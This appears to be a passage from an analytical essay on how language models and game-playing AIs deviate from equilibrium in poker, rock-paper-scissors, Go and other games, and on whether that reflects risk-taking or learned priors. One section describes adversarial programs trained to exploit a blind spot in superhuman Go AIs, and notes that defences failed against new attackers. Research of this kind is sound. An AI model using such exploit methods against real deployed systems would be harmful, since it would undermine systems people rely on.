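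The agent learned by reinforcement learning, playing against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and a fixed set of hand-written weak players. The weak players included a "maniac", which raises almost every time, and a "folder", which almost always gives up. The past versions had weaknesses that nobody had designed, so the agent could not succeed just by memorising the hand-written players.

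Murgoci and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em and in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting. Some test opponents were the weak players from training, and others were new. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, a standard unit of betting. The ceiling is what a player could earn on average with full knowledge of each opponent's strategy.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | AlphaExploitem | Ceiling |
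|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem earned more than twice as much as equilibrium play in all four comparisons. Against new opponents in Leduc poker, it reached about 60 per cent of the ceiling, compared with 28 per cent for equilibrium play. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, the same network earned no more than equilibrium play against new opponents in either game, so its advantage against them came from adapting to their play.

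In the Kuhn results, equilibrium play also gained nothing from some opponents' errors. It broke even on average against the maniac and against the "nit", which bets only with a king, although a best response would have won 0.25 from each.

It is less clear whether AlphaExploitem can itself be exploited. Murgoci and colleagues take its near break-even result against a fixed equilibrium strategy as evidence that its gains did not weaken its basic play. But a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks rock also breaks even against equilibrium play. Measuring exploitability would require an opponent trained to beat AlphaExploitem. All but one of the test opponents kept to a single strategy, and the exception switched between the maniac's style and the folder's every 50 hands. Both games are also tiny compared with Texas Hold'em.

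### Cycles and the spinning top

The three-option example assumes that every option has a counter of about the same strength. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such cycles, in which strategies beat one another in turn, are most common among players of middling skill and rarer towards both the worst play and the best. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top standing on its point, with height representing a strategy's strength and width representing the number of cycles among strategies of that strength.

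A strategy in a cycle has to beat one member and lose to another. A very weak chess player beats almost no one, and a perfect player would never lose. Players in between know how to punish some mistakes but still make others, so X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X.

Czarnecki and colleagues used the fact that play unfolds over time to prove that a wide class of games has this shape. They also looked for it in nine real games. Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker did not fit, and the data for the strategy game StarCraft II were skewed. Blotto is an understandable exception because both players commit their troops at once. Even a sensible allocation therefore has a counter, and the strategies that an equilibrium mixes can form cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do.

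*JiangJun* (2023) profiles more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, by Elo rating and reports that they also fit the spinning-top shape. A separate analysis by average win rate supports this, with cycles most numerous between 40 and 60 per cent and rarer towards either extreme. But the number of cycles also depends on how many strategies fall in each range. Forty strategies form nearly nine times as many groups of three as twenty do, so a crowded middle would contain more cycles even if every group were equally likely to form one.

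If the hypothesis holds for language models, a field that improves from weak to middling skill should develop more cycles, which give unusual play more chances to succeed as a well-chosen counter. Those chances should become scarcer as models approach best play. A plainly better move, like D, can improve results at any level below perfect play.

In games that require randomness, the hypothesis may matter less than whether models learn to randomise. An informed opponent could gain very little from GPT-6 Astra's repetition in the generated card games, but much more from models' predictable choices in Foster's matching pennies.

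### Conditions for a profitable departure

A player benefits from departing from common play when the field is making an error, the player can detect that error and handle the positions that follow, and opponents are slow to adapt.

A popular choice may be a good one. If chess models favour the Sicilian Defence because it is sound, a rare reply has no advantage just because it is rare. A player can exploit a common choice only if some available reply does better against it than common play does.

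Large errors are also much easier to detect than small ones. If an opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time, the observed share of A will typically be two standard errors above one-third after about seven rounds. If it plays A 40 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally, the excess over one-third is less than a fifth as large, and reaching two standard errors takes about 200 rounds. Always playing B against this opponent would earn only 0.1 a round.

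Detection is slower still in poker, because each kind of decision comes up only occasionally. Li and Huang built a program that departs from equilibrium only after it has statistical evidence of an error. They estimate that it needs roughly 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. In 800 hands of Leduc, each kind of situation comes up only tens of times. Against 12 opponents that each made many small errors, the program began exploiting one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In Game Arena's poker, a model sees at most 100 hands of history, so by this standard it could confirm only large mistakes.

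Knowledge from outside the match can shorten the search. AlphaExploitem trained against many kinds of weak player, so it started with some information about which weaknesses to look for. A player who knows which language model it faces can also study copies of that model in advance. Both approaches rely on the opponent resembling earlier ones, and Johanson and colleagues' unhedged responses show how much a player can lose when it doesn't.

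Choosing B helps less if the player handles it badly. Suppose that in a longer game, inexperience with the resulting positions means that B beats A only 75 per cent of the time. B's value against the original field then falls from 0.6 to 0.25, and it would fall to zero if B won only 57 per cent of its games against A. Common openings are likely to appear more often than rare ones in a language model's training text, so leaving them may make the model play worse too. Leaving them helps only if the unfamiliar position hurts opponents more than the player who chose it.

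Opponents can adapt during a match as well as between contests, and some may set traps. Li and Huang tested an opponent that played badly until their program began to exploit it, then switched to the best counter-strategy. Their program calculates the worst-case loss of every new strategy before using it and rejects any that could lose more than 0.15 chips a hand. Against this opponent, it lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. Without the limit, its expected loss on single hands reached 3.24 chips.

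The limit also reduces what a player can win. Against six weak opponents, doubling the limit from 0.15 to 0.30 raised the program's average gain from 0.160 to 0.234 chips a hand.

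## What unusual play has earned

Several language models in Game Arena's poker contest played far from equilibrium. Grok 4, a model from xAI, re-raised much more often than any rival and finished third of ten. How much credit its style deserves for that result depends on its opponents.

### Ten models and 900,000 hands

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues matched every pair of ten leading models as of February 2026 at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount up to all its chips. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000, or 180,000 per model. Both players started every hand with 200 chips, so no model could go broke or build up a larger stack over successive hands.

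Each pair of models played every pre-shuffled deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. A model that held aces against kings in the first round held the kings in the second. This removes much of the luck, but not all, because the same cards lead to different pots when the models bet differently.

Before each deal, one player puts in a small blind of 1 chip and the other a big blind of 2. The player with the small blind acts first and can fold, call or make an opening raise. Against an opening raise, the other player can fold, call or re-raise. The researchers measure winnings in big blinds per 100 hands, so a result of 10 means a profit of 20 chips every 100 hands.

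The table shows, as percentages, how often each model opened with a raise from the small blind and how often it re-raised or folded when facing an opening raise.

| Model | Opening raises | Re-raises | Folds | Big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8 | 35.4 | 7.6 | +46.6 (40 to 54) |
| o3 | 87.4 | 34.3 | 21.9 | +29.7 (22 to 38) |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 56.7 | 12.5 | +27.1 (15 to 39) |
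| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.7 | 12.3 | 22.8 | +17.6 (12 to 24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 16.3 | 14.4 | +12.8 (6 to 20) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 16.0 | 34.2 | +5.5 (0 to 12) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.4 | 28.8 | 24.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.8 | 6.0 | 43.8 | −15.2 (−19 to −11) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.8 | 31.1 | 23.5 | −19.2 (−27 to −10) |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3 | 18.3 | 20.8 | −94.9 (−103 to −87) |

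GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. A player who always folds loses the small blind in half the hands and the big blind in the other half, or 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Grok 4's re-raises

Grok 4 re-raised 56.7 per cent of the time when it faced an opening raise, compared with 35.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, the next highest. Grok 4 also called less often than any other model, at 30.8 per cent.

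This may have worked because six of the ten models made an opening raise with more than 85 per cent of their hands, which must include many weak ones. Suppose an opponent raises to 3 big blinds and Grok re-raises to 9, adding 8 big blinds to win the 4 already in the pot. If the opponent folds at least two-thirds of the time, re-raising does no worse than folding, even with a hand that always loses when the opponent stays in.

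An opponent that opens with 95 per cent of its hands and continues against a re-raise with only the best 30 per cent of all hands folds 68 per cent of the time, so Grok profits by re-raising with any cards. If the opponent opens with half its hands but continues with the same 30 per cent, it folds only 40 per cent of the time, and re-raising with a hopeless hand costs Grok 3.2 big blinds more than folding. The published statistics don't include how often each model folded to a re-raise, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

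Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 profited mainly by exploiting weaker opponents, and the match results support this conclusion. Grok had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but a model can lose most of its matches and still profit if its wins are much larger than its losses. Grok's record against GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 per cent of matches, was the most one-sided in the contest.

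Chips only move between the models, so the ten results add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68 per cent of what the four losing models lost. Its opponents won an average of 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands from it. If Grok won that much, about two-fifths of its profit came from GPT-5 mini, and its average against the other eight models would be about 19 big blinds instead of 27. Grok's 90 per cent record suggests that it won more. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 also won the average amount from GPT-5 mini, its average against the other eight would be about 3 instead of 12.8.

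Grok's result is also the least certain in the table. Its interval is three times as wide as that of Gemini 3 Pro, the model that re-raised least. Re-raises make pots larger and results more variable. Measuring Grok's winnings as precisely as Gemini's would take about nine times as many hands.

The averages don't show whether Grok adapted to its opponents. The hand history in its prompt gave it enough information to work out which opponents folded too often. But a model that re-raised everyone at the same rate would also have earned most from the opponents that handled re-raises worst. Comparing Grok's re-raise rate between opponents, and between the start and end of each 100-hand block, would help distinguish adaptation from a fixed strategy that worked well against these opponents.

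### Too cautious and too loose

Gemini 3 Pro was unusual in the opposite direction. It re-raised 6.0 per cent of the time, folded 43.8 per cent and made an opening raise with barely half its hands. It lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

An opponent that folds 43.8 per cent of the time makes almost any raise against it worthwhile. The smallest opening raise, to 2 big blinds, costs the player in the small blind another 1.5 big blinds and gains 1.5 if the opponent folds. To break even, the raiser needs to recover only about a third of a big blind, on average, from each pot in which the opponent continues.

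This may be why GPT-5 mini, the worst player in the field, beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65 per cent of their matches. It also beat Gemini 3 Flash, which folded second most often, in 55 per cent. GPT-5 mini raised with 98.3 per cent of its hands, which worked reasonably well against these two cautious opponents, but it lost to the other seven by wide margins. Match wins don't show who won more chips, but the results illustrate how an unusual habit can help against some opponents and hurt badly against others.

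### Why style alone does not predict profit

OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast played almost the same way before the dealer revealed the first shared cards (the flop). Their rates of opening raises, re-raises, calls and folds were within four percentage points of each other. Yet o3 won 29.7 big blinds per 100 hands, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost 19.2. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both played about 90% of hands or more, but their results were 141 big blinds apart.

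These statistics describe only the first round of betting, and up to three more follow. They also leave out bet sizes and which hands a model chose to raise. A player that re-raises a third of the time has the same percentage whether it does so with its best hands or a random selection. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that play after the flop may account for much of the difference in results.

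With only ten models, one unusual case can also change how style appears to relate to profit. The correlation between the share of hands played and winnings is 0.21 across all ten models but 0.75 without GPT-5 mini, so the evidence for playing more hands looks strong only when that model is excluded. For re-raises, the correlation with winnings across all ten is 0.38, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong benefit, no benefit or moderate harm.

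Testing more models would narrow that interval but wouldn't show what causes the profit. A model that plays well after the flop can profitably enter more pots, so skill may produce both the aggressive style and the profit. The same problem affects *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, in which Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs and entered the programs in six-player games. The better models' programs tended to be balanced or aggressive and the weaker models' more defensive, but better programmers may simply have written programs that bet more. An experiment could isolate the effect of re-raising by changing how often one model re-raises and keeping the rest of its play the same.

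GPT-5.2's success seems to depend less on the particular opponents. It beat all nine rivals in Game Arena and had the highest rating of 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which seats ten players at a table. It also played unusually, folding to only 7.6 per cent of opening raises, the lowest rate in Game Arena.

### Against near-equilibrium play

Beating other models doesn't show that a model plays well, because the others may be weak. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models against a stronger and more stable opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to the other player. GTO Wizard AI had earlier beaten Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, while a strong professional typically wins about 5.

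Each model played 5,000 hands. The researchers corrected for luck with a method that makes the results as precise as those from ten times as many uncorrected hands. Every model lost. GPT-5.3 did best at −16.0, followed by GPT-5.4 at −17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 at −20.4. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, scored −136.2.

A model's exploitability is at least as large as its loss to any one opponent, since a best response would win at least as much as that opponent did. The best model lost at least three times a strong professional's usual profit to a program that did not search for its mistakes, so it is highly exploitable.

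The true room for improvement is probably larger, because GTO Wizard AI never adjusts to its opponent and so doesn't punish a player for choosing sound actions in the wrong proportions. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised only with its very best starting hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised.

Three models played in both contests, and Grok 4's position reversed. The table gives results in big blinds per 100 hands.

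| Model | Against the Game Arena field | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |

Grok 4 won the most of the three from other language models and lost the most to near-equilibrium play. Its loss was close to the 64.6 lost by a program that always folded. These results fit a style that takes money from weak players but is unsound. The comparison is imperfect because the stacks in Provost and colleagues' games were twice as deep, which makes large pots more costly, and the models could not see earlier hands, so they could not adapt. If the margins are standard errors, the gap between Grok and Gemini is slightly less than two standard errors.

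An undergraduate thesis by Li (2026) found a similar reversal with a poker program that mixes equilibrium play with exploitation. The program failed to beat Slumbot but won substantially more than Slumbot did against opponents with clear weaknesses.

Some of the models' losses come from misreading their cards rather than from their style of play, and a bet that looks bold may result from the same error. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, for instance by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

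Newer models have done somewhat better against the same opponent. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) report that with an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. They then built a program that reads the cards and betting correctly, retrieves expert players' written advice for that type of situation, and restricts the model to reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 and Opus 4.7 lost 8.7, though the margin of error for Opus was 6.4.

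Li and colleagues argue that the models already have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply the right principle at the right moment. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the program also prevents misreadings and rules out poor bets. But unusual play mostly led to losses against an opponent this strong, and the experiment shows that these models could gain a good deal by playing more conventionally, at least by the standards of expert poker.

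### Finding a pattern during a match

Profit in poker is weak evidence that a model can find an opponent's weakness, because a fixed style can happen to suit the opponents it faces. Rock-paper-scissors tests this ability more directly. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games against 15 simple bots, and compared the results with those of 411 people who had faced the same bots in an earlier study. A win added 3 points and a loss subtracted 1, so the equilibrium strategy was still to play each move a third of the time.

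Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time. One rule was to play whatever beats the opponent's last move. Against that bot, a player who has just chosen rock can expect paper and should choose scissors, then paper, then rock again, which wins about nine rounds in ten. To win more than a third of rounds, a player must depart from equilibrium in a way that suits the bot's rule.

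Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. They found the patterns sooner, although people who played long enough reached similar win rates. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it could not use a long history. No group did much better than chance against the bot with the most complex fixed rule.

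The other eight bots looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. To win, the player has to anticipate that prediction. If the bot predicts rock, it plays paper, so the player should play scissors. Against the two hardest of these bots, people and GPT-OSS-120B won less often than random play would have. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than random.

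Wang and colleagues also searched automatically for short programs that could predict each player's moves. The program that best fitted people counted how often the opponent had used each option. The best program for Gemini kept separate counts for each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 divided the counts further. None allowed for an opponent who was also modelling the player, which fits the poor results against the adaptive bots. These programs are only hypotheses about how the players chose, since several methods could produce similar moves.

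A model that can exploit a weak opponent also needs to recognise a strong one. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* tested this with a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and uses each horse once. In every round, both players secretly choose a horse, and the faster one wins a point. If the opponent runs its horses from fastest to slowest, the other player can lose the first round with its slowest horse and then win the remaining six by always playing a horse one step faster than the opponent's.

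Choosing horses at random is an equilibrium in this game. Each of the player's horses is then equally likely to meet each of the opponent's, so both players average 3.5 points whatever the opponent does. In every round of the experiment, each model received a random suggestion of which horse to play, which it could ignore. This was meant to separate the decision to randomise from the ability to do so.

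The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistently beat the two weaker ones, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro. Random play would have broken even on average, so the advantage must have come from choosing horses in an order that suited the opponent. Doubao, for example, kept using its fastest horse early and never adapted. Against one another, the stronger models took the random horse more often, mainly when the prompt included the fact that random play was the equilibrium. When the prompt instead included the story of Tian Ji and encouragement to make clever plans, even they sometimes became predictable.

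Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the exact margins mean little. The measure of randomness is also based only on how often a model took the horse on offer, so it would miss a model that randomised in other ways. Still, the results suggest that some 2025 models could vary how far they departed from equilibrium depending on the opponent, which Grok 4's overall averages cannot show.

### A losing style that beat superhuman Go programs

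Play that looks poor can also beat a strong opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. Their program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it could learn to beat that copy without having to become good at Go in general.

Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The attacker let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring itself. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. The unhedged poker strategies that Johanson and colleagues built similarly beat their target heavily but played poorly against other opponents.

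KataGo had probably met few such rings in training, because strong players seldom create them. Self-play corrects the mistakes that a program's own games expose, so a program that never tries a strategy gets little practice defending against it. The same attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and expert human players could use it without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on positions built by hand, repeated training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

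These attackers had an advantage over entrants in an ordinary contest because they could practise against an unchanging copy of their opponent. Go also, unlike poker, has no hidden information. KataGo lost because it misjudged certain positions, and choosing its moves more randomly would not have corrected that.

### Options that current models neglect

Language models can neglect an option even when the prompt describes it. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) uses a card game where an Attack card leaves the opponent owing extra turns. A player who owes turns can reply with another Attack, which is called stacking. Agents trained by self-play stacked in 31.9 per cent of their attacks. Gemma 4 31B did so in 3.7 per cent and Qwen3-30B in 0.6 per cent, although the prompt stated the rule in full.

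Misunderstanding the list of legal moves probably doesn't explain the models' neglect of stacking, since Gemma named an illegal move only 21 times in 135,319 decisions and Qwen never did. But the gap in stacking overstates that neglect if the trained agents had more chances to stack. An opponent who attacks more often creates more of these chances by leaving the player owing turns more often. Gemma made 104 of its 246 stacks in 200 games against an opponent who played at random, because that opponent attacked often. Against the trained agents alone, Gemma's stacking rate was 2.4 per cent and Qwen's was 0.4 per cent. The comparison also doesn't show how many more games either model would have won by stacking more.

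A rare strategy seems to have worked for some models in StarCraft: Brood War, a game in which both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* describes 171 matches between coding agents. Agents running on OpenAI's Codex often sent a worker across the map early in the game to attack the opponent's workers or buildings. A single worker does little damage, but opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else meanwhile.

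The strongest Codex version, Astra at its highest reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games. Swerdlow reports the early attacks from watching games and doesn't compare results with and without them, so it's unclear how much they contributed. Claude Fable, which usually tried the more conventional approach of building an economy and developing better units, won 15 of its 18 games.

Swerdlow also thinks a beginner could have beaten every agent with a photon rush, a simple and well-known strategy of building defensive cannons beside the opponent's base at the start of the game. Nobody tested this in these matches.

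A model may also miss an option because of what it fails to notice. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a game of Civilization VI in which an agent led India under Gandhi, a leader suited to religious play, but concentrated on science. France spread its religion across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them, but it saw only the information it requested. Its neglect of religion is therefore poor evidence that it compared the routes to victory and preferred science.

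## Risk-taking or a different learned prior

A player that makes a bet the rest of the field avoids may have a different attitude to risk and accept worse odds than the others would. It may also estimate the odds to be better than the others do, possibly because of its learned prior.

Risk attitude is how a player who knows the odds values a gamble compared with a sure result of equal average value. Suppose a player can keep 100 chips or toss a fair coin for 200 chips or nothing. Both choices are worth 100 chips on average. A risk-neutral player has no preference, a risk-averse player keeps the chips, and a risk-loving player tosses the coin. The player has to know the coin is fair, because otherwise its choice might reflect a guess about the coin.

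A learned prior can affect a choice in three ways. The model may have expectations about opponents, for example that most players fold to a very large bet. It may have expectations about the option itself, for example that large bluffs tend to be profitable in a certain position, without any estimate of how often an opponent folds. Or it may have a habit of choosing the option before any reasoning. Gemma 4 seems to have had such a habit in one version of Foster's matching pennies, where it always picked the option listed first, although the order did not affect the options' value.

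Training may shape a model's risk attitude too, so tracing a choice back to training doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### One bluff, two explanations

Suppose a player with 100 chips can stake them all on a bluff. It ends with 200 chips if the opponent folds and with none otherwise. Let 0 chips be worth 0, 200 chips be worth 1, and keeping the 100 chips be worth *v*. If the player thinks the opponent will fold with probability *q*, the bluff is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*, so the player bluffs when *q* is greater than *v*.

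A risk-neutral player has a *v* of 0.5. A player with a *v* of 0.35 is strongly risk-loving, because it would give up 100 chips for anything better than a 35 per cent chance of 200, which is worth only 70 chips on average.

A risk-neutral player who thinks the opponent will fold 55 per cent of the time will bluff, and so will a risk-lover with a *v* of 0.35 who thinks the opponent will fold 40 per cent of the time. Someone watching either player learns only that *q* exceeds *v*, and learns nothing more from seeing the same bluff another hundred times. A player who bluffs out of habit, without estimating anything, would look the same.

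Once both players learn that this opponent folds 45 per cent of the time, the neutral player stops bluffing and the risk-lover carries on. At that rate, bluffing leaves a player with 90 chips on average, 10 fewer than not bluffing. The neutral player had therefore been bluffing by mistake, whereas the risk-lover gives up the 10 chips willingly.

### From a bold move to a taste for risk

A common argument runs: the model chose a rare, high-variance option, so it likes risk. The conclusion follows only with several further premises:

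1. The option's results really do vary more than those of the alternatives.
2. The player knows the odds.
3. It expects what the other players expect.
4. The results have more than two values.
5. The move was not a mistake.

An option can be rare without being risky. Gemini 3 Pro stood out in Game Arena's poker partly because it folded so often. When an option's results vary widely, its average may still be high enough to attract a cautious player. In the bluff above, a 90 per cent chance of a fold gives an average of 180 chips with a standard deviation of 60. Keeping 100 chips has no variance, yet a clearly risk-averse player with a *v* of 0.8 would bluff.

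The definition of risk attitude requires known odds, but players seldom know all of them. A poker player can calculate the chance of drawing a particular card but has to guess how often an opponent will fold. The player may also misread its own cards, as GPT-5.3 sometimes did, and make a huge bet that it considers safe. Attitudes to known and unknown odds can also differ, since a player who enjoys betting on a fair coin may refuse to bet on how an unfamiliar opponent will act.

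The comparison with other players assumes that they turned down the same gamble this player took. If the others estimate that an opponent folds 40 per cent of the time and this player estimates 55 per cent, their estimates describe different gambles. Such differences can arise by chance in training, as they did between copies of AlphaZero, without any difference in risk attitude.

Mistakes can make a model look bold or cautious. The model may misunderstand a rule, or the software may happen to draw an unlikely token. In Game Arena's poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain, a model that gives two illegal replies in a row automatically checks, or folds if there is a bet to call. A few folds in the record may therefore come from illegal replies rather than caution.

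### When only winning counts

The premise about more than two values matters because many contests end in just a win or a loss. Suppose a player values a win at *a* and a loss at *b*, with *a* greater than *b*. An option that wins with probability *p* is worth *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*) on average. Since *a* − *b* is positive, this average rises with *p* whatever the two values are. Every player who wants to win should therefore choose the option with the highest chance of winning, regardless of risk attitude.

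Trying to win often means gambling when behind. Suppose a player trails by 10 points near the end of a game. Steady play would leave the margin unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Wild play would lose another 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the margins follow a normal distribution, steady play wins about 2 per cent of the time and wild play 21 per cent. With a lead of 10 points, steady play wins 98 per cent of the time and wild play 70 per cent. A player who only wants to win can therefore look reckless when behind and careful when ahead.

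Risk attitude matters again when a game can end in a draw. A chess player may have to choose between a safe draw and a line that wins 45 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. A player who values a draw at half a win should take the draw, while one who values it at 0.4 of a win should play the line. But a low value for a draw doesn't have to reflect a taste for risk, since a player who must win the last round to take the tournament gets nothing from a draw.

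Chips can mislead in the same way. Suppose two poker players with 100 chips each play until one has all 200, and only the final winner matters. The value of keeping 100 chips is then the player's chance of winning the match from there, which is 0.5 for equal players. A much weaker player might have only a 35 per cent chance, so it should risk everything on a bluff that works 40 per cent of the time. Its *v* is the same as the risk-lover's but comes entirely from its estimate of its own skill. A stronger player with a 60 per cent chance should refuse both that bluff and a fair coin toss.

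### What choices alone reveal

It is difficult to recover both beliefs and values from choices, which decision theorists call the identification problem. One bluff can't reveal both *q* and *v* because it is a single fact about two unknown numbers. Many different bets would narrow the possibilities. But as Tsakas explains in *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), even a complete record of someone's choices among bets reveals their beliefs only if we assume that money is worth the same to them whichever event happens.

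In Tsakas's example, an illness has paralysed a man, who may recover within a year. His wife would value extra money more if he recovered and she could spend it with him. An insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent about buying it. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think there is a 10 per cent chance that he stays paralysed. If money is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference means she thinks the chance is 25 per cent.

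Choices depend on the probability of an event multiplied by the value of the result, so raising one and lowering the other in proportion leaves every choice unchanged. A player who thinks the opponent folds 55 per cent of the time, and values chips equally either way, makes the same bets as one who thinks the figure is 40 per cent but values chips 1.375 times as much after a fold and 0.75 times as much after a call. Someone who enjoys a successful bluff for its own sake might somewhat resemble the second player.

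Leonard Savage, who developed much of the theory, knew about this. "The problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it", he wrote to the economist Robert Aumann.

Tsakas suggests getting round this problem with bets on a second event, in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, his wife doesn't care which he received, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs. Suppose they show that she would put the chance he had the drug at 60 per cent if he recovers and 20 per cent if he doesn't. It follows from the laws of probability that she expects him to recover with probability 90 per cent on the drug and 60 per cent on the placebo. The method still assumes that she doesn't care which pill he took, but that is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care whether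 he recovers.

Longer games add more unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that try to infer what people want from sequences of their decisions. In a game with ten situations and three actions in each, a full record of how often a player takes each action in each situation provides 20 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in the player's goals, its beliefs about what follows each action, and its patience.

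They also point out that a researcher can fit any such record perfectly by assuming that the player gets a larger reward from whatever it does more often. Saying that a model gambles because it loves gambling can be an explanation of this kind. It fits all the past choices but may not predict what the model will do when the rules or the opponents change.

Researchers usually separate what a player values from what it expects by assuming one and inferring the other from its choices. For example, they may assume that the player's expectations match the true odds, then infer what it values.

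### Tennis servers

Professional tennis suits the second approach because servers presumably want to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. If servers were playing a mixed-strategy equilibrium, every serve strategy would give them the same chance of winning the service game, but in the data the chances differed. The researchers then calculated a best response for each server and found that most elite servers could have won significantly more often by using it.

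Rawat and Rust treat the server's reward as 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With only two results, a taste for risk can't explain why a server picks a direction that wins less often. Researchers can then infer how much the server thinks each kind of serve helps, if they make some further assumptions about the form of the server's beliefs.

The assumption about goals could be wrong. A server might be saving energy for the next set, or might especially hate double-faulting. It is also unclear how far professionals depart from equilibrium. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched equilibrium very closely. If so, male professionals' beliefs about their serves contain few errors to explain.

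### What the poker models were asked to do

Grok 4's frequent re-raising in Game Arena might also reflect a taste for risk. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues removed some of the ordinary reasons for taking or avoiding risk by resetting both players' chips before every hand and telling the models to maximise their average winnings.

A model that follows this instruction is risk-neutral about chips. Its *v* in the bluff example is 0.5, and only its expectations can lead it to bluff. Grok also had some basis for expecting folds, because the hand history included its opponents' cards even for hands that ended in a fold, so it could see how weak their opening raises often were.

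The size of the bets also counts against the risk explanation. In the earlier example of a re-raise from 3 big blinds to 9 with a hopeless hand, Grok ends with 99 big blinds if it folds, 103 if the re-raise works and 91 if it fails. A risk-neutral player needs the opponent to fold at least 66.7 per cent of the time. A player who values chips by the square of its stack is extremely risk-loving, with a *v* of only 0.25 in the 100-chip bluff, but here it still needs a fold at least 65.3 per cent of the time. A strong taste for risk barely changes this decision because the bet is small compared with the stack, while a modest change in how often the player expects a fold can reverse it.

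That calculation has limits. A re-raise can lead to much bigger bets later in the hand, where risk attitude matters more, and a model might favor large pots regardless of expected winnings. It is also unclear whether Grok followed the instruction. All ten models received it, yet their re-raise rates differed widely, which could reflect different expectations or differences in how closely they followed the instruction.

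Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Grok re-raised with its worst hands more often than Claude re-raised across its whole range. This could happen without a taste for risk. A re-raise with a terrible hand makes money mainly when the opponent folds, so it suits a player who expects folds. A general belief that aggression pays, or a habit of re-raising almost anything, would produce the same pattern.

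### Temperament in a simulated nuclear crisis

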